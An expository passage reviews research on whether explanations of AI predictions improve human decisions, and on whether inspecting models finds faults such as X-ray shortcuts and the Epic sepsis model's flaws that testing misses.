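In many earlier experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the models were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will improve their accuracy, but letting the model decide alone would be more accurate still.

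Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the model's answer and confidence, and most of these also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME highlighted or a phrase that one of the researchers picked. For logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves.

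People who saw the model's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights judged 88% correctly. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The researchers then looked separately at the cases the model got right and wrong. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5%. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the mistakes may have been obvious enough that participants learned to rely on the model less.

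Better explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Phrases picked by a researcher worked no better than LIME's highlights. In a pilot study, the model was a logistic regression and the highlights came directly from its weights. These highlights were faithful explanations, but they too made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with the model's uncertain answers, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

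The logic questions were a hard test because the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer. Users of language models may often face the same difficulty, since those models can also produce plausible arguments for wrong answers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the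 model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The heatmaps may therefore have recovered about two points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points. Even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

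One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone and work out that the model was using them to estimate age. A readable rule, such as "if the patient is 80 or older, predict pneumonia", would have been much easier to object to. The trial didn't test such a rule, so it is evidence against heatmaps rather than interpretable models.

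Heatmaps add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

### Mazes

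Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think explanations often fail because checking them is too much work. If reading the model's argument takes as long as answering the question, many people will just accept the answer. On this view, overreliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong.

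In one study, 731 people were asked to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without a drawn route, probably because such mazes are easy to solve without help. The route made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, where the maze was hard to solve but the route was still easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route. Writing out the same route as a list ("left, left, up") didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer.

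In the most effective version, the route changed color after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program that can mark the illegal step can already detect the wrong answer without a person's help. The drawn routes were also unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation, whereas a model that misreads an X-ray may well highlight a plausible part of the lung.

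Designers can also make people think for themselves, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people less likely to follow correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions of the system they liked and trusted least, which is another reason to be wary of judging explanations by how much people like them.

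### Explanations that prove the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares this to coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Finding a solution may take an enormous amount of searching, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, a clear route through a maze proves that the AI chose the right exit, whether or not the AI used that route to find it. A route that hits a wall doesn't prove the exit wrong, because another route might lead there.

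Most explanations in this research don't show whether a prediction is correct. The words highlighted in a review show what the model relied on, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime when the model makes it, however clear the model's rules are. But a quotation from a trustworthy source can confirm a factual answer in seconds.

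Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also questionable. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments in which the AI would have done better on its own.

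The rule also seems slightly too strict. A doctor who sees that a model lowered a patient's predicted risk of death because of asthma can't verify whether the patient will survive, but has a good reason to ignore the prediction. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes reveal such an obvious flaw, and they don't extend their argument to people debugging or auditing a model. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing anything else, although it doesn't reveal the right answer.

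Accepting every answer from a model may be sensible when people have no way to check them. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone does best by following every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time, if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong. But if each wrong answer they accept counts as overreliance, they overrely every time the model is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish between judging reliance by its outcomes and judging it by the person's strategy.

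### Averages across many experiments

Several researchers have pooled the results of these experiments, expressing effects in standard deviations so that they can combine experiments with different tasks. An early example, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that adding explanations to a model's advice improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations. It had only 11 comparisons, so the confidence interval was wide, from −0.15 to 0.30.

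*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers many more experiments. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the model's advice alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation in participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one more correct decision in every 100.

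Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its results. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those at low risk, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation, such as a list of important facts or a set of similar cases, made no significant difference.

These averages combine cases where the model's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A small gain in accuracy could therefore come entirely from people agreeing more often with models that were usually right, as may have happened with the used cars.

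*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people working with an AI do better than either alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, though it beat people working alone by 0.64. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

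Who was better at the task did matter. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a hospital can expect its doctors to catch a model's mistakes mainly on cases the doctors could have handled well themselves.

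Few of these experiments resemble work in a hospital, however. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, 20 of which used novices. The interventions tested, including explanations, improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Learning how each case turned out

The poor results may be partly due to how researchers run these experiments. In most of them, participants never learn whether their decisions were right, so they can't discover which of the model's explanations go with its mistakes. Someone who learns that the last three predictions based on a patient's age were wrong has a reason to doubt the next one.

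In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Only ten had conditions where participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.31. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

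The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The interval for the group without feedback, −0.48 to −0.11, is entirely below zero. None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the difference between the groups may have causes other than feedback. For example, experiments that give feedback may use easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the pattern remained, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

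In Bansal's experiment, participants learned the right answer after every review, and with the model's help they did better than either they or the model did alone. But they did about as well when the model helped without giving explanations. Good results in a study that provides both explanations and feedback therefore don't show that the explanations helped. A better test would randomly assign both and count how many wrong predictions people catch.

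A hospital could run such a test while training its staff, using old cases with known diagnoses. After a few dozen cases, a doctor might notice, with or without a heatmap, that Jabbour's biased model kept predicting pneumonia in patients over 80.

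## Does inspection find faults that testing misses?

A doctor looking at one patient's prediction has a few minutes and usually can't find out the right answer. A hospital choosing a model has more time and can look for faults in the whole model, either by testing it on more patients or by having experts read it or study explanations of it. Advocates of readable models and reliabilists disagree about how much inspection adds to testing. Shortcuts are a good way to compare inspection with testing, because a model that relies on a shortcut can easily pass an ordinary test.

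### How a shortcut passes a test

Developers usually train a model on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. If the data contain an accidental pattern, both parts will have it.

Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints "PORTABLE" on the image. The word appears on 450 of the 500 X-rays with pneumonia and on 50 of the 500 without. A model that ignores the lungs and predicts pneumonia whenever it finds the word gets

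450 + 450 = 900 of the 1,000 cases right, or 90%.

The model will also score about 90% on X-rays that the developers held back from training. At Hospital B, staff use the portable machine for half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without. The model gets 250 + 250 = 500 of 1,000 cases right there, which is no better than chance.

Testing another 100,000 patients from Hospital A would only measure the model's 90% accuracy there more precisely. A buyer relying on that test could also choose the wrong model. They would reject a rival that based its predictions on the lungs and was right 80% of the time at both hospitals.

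### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a similar problem in real data (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018). They trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

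Part of the higher score probably came from recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A second network identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Heatmaps highlighted clues such as the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

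To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from those two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one as at the other, the network scored higher on data from the two hospitals but no better in Indiana.

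Outside data exposed this fault, and experiments identified the likely cause. But data from one outside hospital may not be enough. Networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at the NIH did equally well on X-rays from Indiana, yet each did worse on X-rays from the other's training site than on those from its own. A developer who tested them only in Indiana would have missed this difference.

### COVID-19 and the side markers

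Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The X-rays with COVID-19 came from journal articles and websites, and those without it came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore also distinguished X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it.

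The researchers first tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This suggests that the gap didn't arise merely because journals publish images with unusually clear signs of disease.

The team then inspected the networks. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The team also trained a program to redraw COVID-negative X-rays to look COVID-positive. It often changed the markers as well as the lungs.

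The most convincing evidence came from swapping the side markers between X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The swap raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the patient without it about a millionfold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds sharply.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their best argument is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in the Spanish data too, so a network that relied on position could pass the outside test. Still, swapping the markers was itself a test, and it required only running the networks on altered images. The heatmaps helped the researchers decide what to alter.

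Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one suspicious property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, a model could use the same property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Developers can run this check before they train a model, but it finds only the properties they thought to look for.

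### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic, a medical records software company, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their hospital stay. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although Epic kept the formula secret.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) didn't need the sepsis model's formula to find faults in it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis.

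According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, nurses had earlier reported that there were too many alerts, and the university then paused them in April 2020. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, which may have made the model less accurate.

Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considers imprecise.

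The timing of the predictions mattered even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the model's AUC in three ways from 77,582 stays at Michigan:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before doctors also showed signs of suspecting it, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture | 0.47 |

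In about 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognized the problem. Such a prediction may be correct without giving the doctor any new information.

Testing found a lot in this case without inspection, but the case also supports publishing the formula. Epic's first model was a kind of logistic regression, so doctors could probably have read it if the company had let them. Anyone who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just reacting to treatment doctors had already started, and could have run the third test years earlier. They couldn't have learned from the formula alone that the model would miss 67% of cases.

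In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and is therefore harder to read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four American health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Local testing was still necessary because, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's setting, and nobody could have learned this by reading the model.

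Even the new model's measured performance depends on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied it in 31,951 stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The lower figure may be closer to the experience of a nurse, who needs to know how often alerts are right.

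### Wolves in the snow

In these cases the researchers were already looking for a fault. Experiments can show more directly what explanations add, because researchers plant the fault themselves. The best-known experiment of this kind is in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME.

In "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which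 highlighted the snow.

| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 | 25 |

The explanations helped the students see what the classifier was using. But the fault was easy to find, because snow is visible and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, and 12 students had suspected it from the photographs alone. The students also had no good classifier for comparison, so the same result could have occurred if explanations made them distrust every classifier.

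### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In a harder test, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted one of three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Two were visible, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes, and the third was a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to an image switched its prediction to the matching category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

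They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a named concept affects a prediction, and lists of the training images that influenced it most. When the examiner knew what to look for and the shortcut was visible, heatmaps and concept scores could reveal it. Both did much worse with the blur. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the hospital tag even when the network didn't use it.

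An examiner who doesn't know about a shortcut may not check any images that contain it. If the shortcut is a tag on some X-rays, for example, a heatmap of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight it. In these cases, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations couldn't reliably show that a network was faulty. Most of the heatmap methods did produce rather different maps for sound and faulty networks, with similarity scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical. But an examiner usually has only one network, so they can't make this comparison.

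The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median scores.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
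|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, though people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated it a point lower than the sound one. So the explanations probably raised some doubt, which might be enough to prompt further tests. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model, and a warning without explanations didn't help at all.

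*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Both papers could be right, because a computer could measure a difference between two sets of explanations that a person wouldn't notice.

These experiments tested explanations of black boxes. A rule list has a real advantage over them, because an examiner can read a rule about a hospital tag without first suspecting it or choosing the right image. But readers can still overlook a faulty rule, as the pneumonia team did. A stronger test of Rudin's claim would be to plant faults in readable models and count how many of them experts find.

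### Equal scores, different models

A test can also fail to distinguish models that will behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification. It follows from the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the data about equally well, so the training data and the test score don't determine which one a developer gets.

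Researchers trained copies of a neural network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The copies got nearly the same scores on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran "stress tests", which check how a model behaves under a particular change. For example, they tested networks that detect eye disease on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' scores differed much more on the stress tests, and the ordinary test results hadn't shown which copies would do well.

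In the X-ray example, suppose one model examines the lungs, another looks for the word "PORTABLE", and both are right 90% of the time at Hospital A. A developer choosing by test score would have no reason to prefer either, and could give Hospital B the label model even if its accuracy there falls to 50% while the lung model's stays at 90%.

Readable models have the same problem, as with the 1,365 small decision trees for the COMPAS data. But experts can reject a tree that uses an implausible rule, whereas they can't choose between copies of a neural network by comparing millions of weights. They can stress-test both kinds of model, but somebody has to think of the right tests, and a developer who has never considered the type of camera won't test the model with a new one.

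### Do readable models hold up better elsewhere?

If readable models rely on shortcuts less often, they should lose less accuracy when conditions change. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of how such models perform on changed data. It compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no answer. The researchers tested each method first on data like its training data, then on data they had deliberately made different.

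For numerical predictions, they withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes from training. For example, a house-price model might train on the cheapest three-quarters of houses and then price the most expensive quarter. For yes-or-no predictions, they changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two.

When predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines (the additive models with one curve per fact), symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) and additive neural networks stayed at the top of the ranking, while decision trees and polynomial formulas dropped. The trees probably dropped because each branch predicts an average of past outcomes, so a tree can't predict a price higher than any it has seen. Lasso, a linear method that leaves out unhelpful facts, held up relatively well. When predicting yes-or-no answers, most of the methods did about equally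 well.

Billa and colleagues didn't compare the readable methods with a black-box model. Their results can help a hospital choose between those methods, but don't show whether any of them copes with change better than a neural network or boosted trees. They also tested artificial changes, such as altering how many patients in the data were sick. That is different from moving a model to a hospital where a label on an X-ray no longer correlates with the disease.

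More direct comparisons are scarce and hard to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models on the COVID-19 X-rays, including a logistic regression, and these lost as much performance on outside data as the full network did. But the regression used 1,024 features that a neural network had extracted from the images, so nobody could have usefully read it. The result is evidence against the idea that simplicity protects a model from shortcuts, but not against models that people can read.

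Epic's two sepsis models are a slightly better comparison, since both use medical records. The newer model, which uses boosted trees, outperformed the older logistic regression at all four health systems. But Epic had also revised its approach in other ways, and each health system had adjusted the new model to its own past patients, so the improvement may have had little to do with the type of model.

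Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's first model with another logistic regression, which used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patients' backgrounds, but no doctors' orders. On predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.62 and the other had 0.60. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors suspected sepsis, the AUCs fell to 0.47 and 0.51. Neither model was useful on the remaining predictions, but the AUC of the model without doctors' orders fell less. Since both models were logistic regressions, their inputs probably explain the difference.

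A better experiment would train a readable model and a black box on the same data from one hospital, then test both, unchanged, at several others. It should also test a copy of the readable model that doctors at the first hospital had corrected beforehand. Being readable didn't make Caruana's pneumonia model safer until somebody edited it, so a comparison without this editing would miss the main advantage that advocates of readable models claim.

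### Using both

Inspection is most useful when a misleading pattern in the training data also appears in the outside test data. If other hospitals also treat pneumonia patients with asthma quickly, a model that calls these patients low-risk would score well on those hospitals' records, but a doctor who read the rule would object. The patients' position in the COVID-19 X-rays is another example, since it worked as a shortcut in both sets of data.

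Testing is better than inspection at finding failures that don't come from a visibly wrong rule. A sepsis model could miss most cases, raise too many alerts or need a different threshold at each hospital, even if all its inputs make medical sense. A hospital also has to keep testing a model after adopting it, because a new disease can change the results even when the formula stays the same.

Inspection and testing can both miss some faults, such as using the cost of care to measure how ill patients are. To find that fault, someone has to question the choice of outcome and check the predictions against a direct measure of illness.

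Combining inspection and testing helps most when each guides the other. Suppose one X-ray in 100 has a certain visible label, and a model is wrong about all of these and right about the rest. If a buyer tested the model on 300 random X-rays, about three would have the label, and the model would score about 99%, which would probably satisfy the buyer. If a heatmap highlighted the label, the buyer could then test the model on 30 X-rays that have it and find that the model gets every one wrong.

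The heatmap might also be a false alarm, like those in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The buyer could check by covering the label and running the model again. If the predictions stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the label, and the hospital wouldn't have to reject a good model because of a misleading heatmap.
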